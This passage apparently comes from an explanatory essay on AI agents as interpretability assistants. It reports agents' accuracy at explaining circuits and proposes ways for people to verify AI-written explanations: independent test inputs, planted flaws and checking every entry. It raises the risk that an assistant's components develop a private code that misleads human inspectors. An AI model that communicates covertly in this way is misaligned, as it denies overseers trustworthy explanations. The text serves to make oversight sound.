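*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also warns that agents may recall published explanations. In one of its experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components, while GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. No model was consistently the best. Such agents can save researchers time, but an error rate of one in five is too high for an audit that relies on every component.

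*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants specifically to understand other models. One part of the assistant compresses a network's activations into a short list of concepts, and another predicts the network's behaviour from that list alone. People can inspect the list and test the predictions. However, the two parts may develop a private code. Natural language autoencoders can do this too, when a false description still identifies the right activation. To address this, the paper proposes rewarding the assistant for explanations that help a person, or a language model standing in for one, answer questions.

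People would still have to decide what the program is for and which errors matter. They should choose the test inputs themselves, or have someone independent choose them, and use ordinary code to compare the program's probabilities with the network's. This check doesn't require trusting the AI system that wrote the program. They should also test that system on planted flaws, as in the audit of clinical models, but without telling it which kinds to look for.

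Names and explanations need their own checks. In a long program, people could test only a sample of them, which would probably miss a rare problem. If a table of 100,000 entries contains one dangerous entry, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. People would need to search the whole table to find it, and define "dangerous" precisely enough to check the results.
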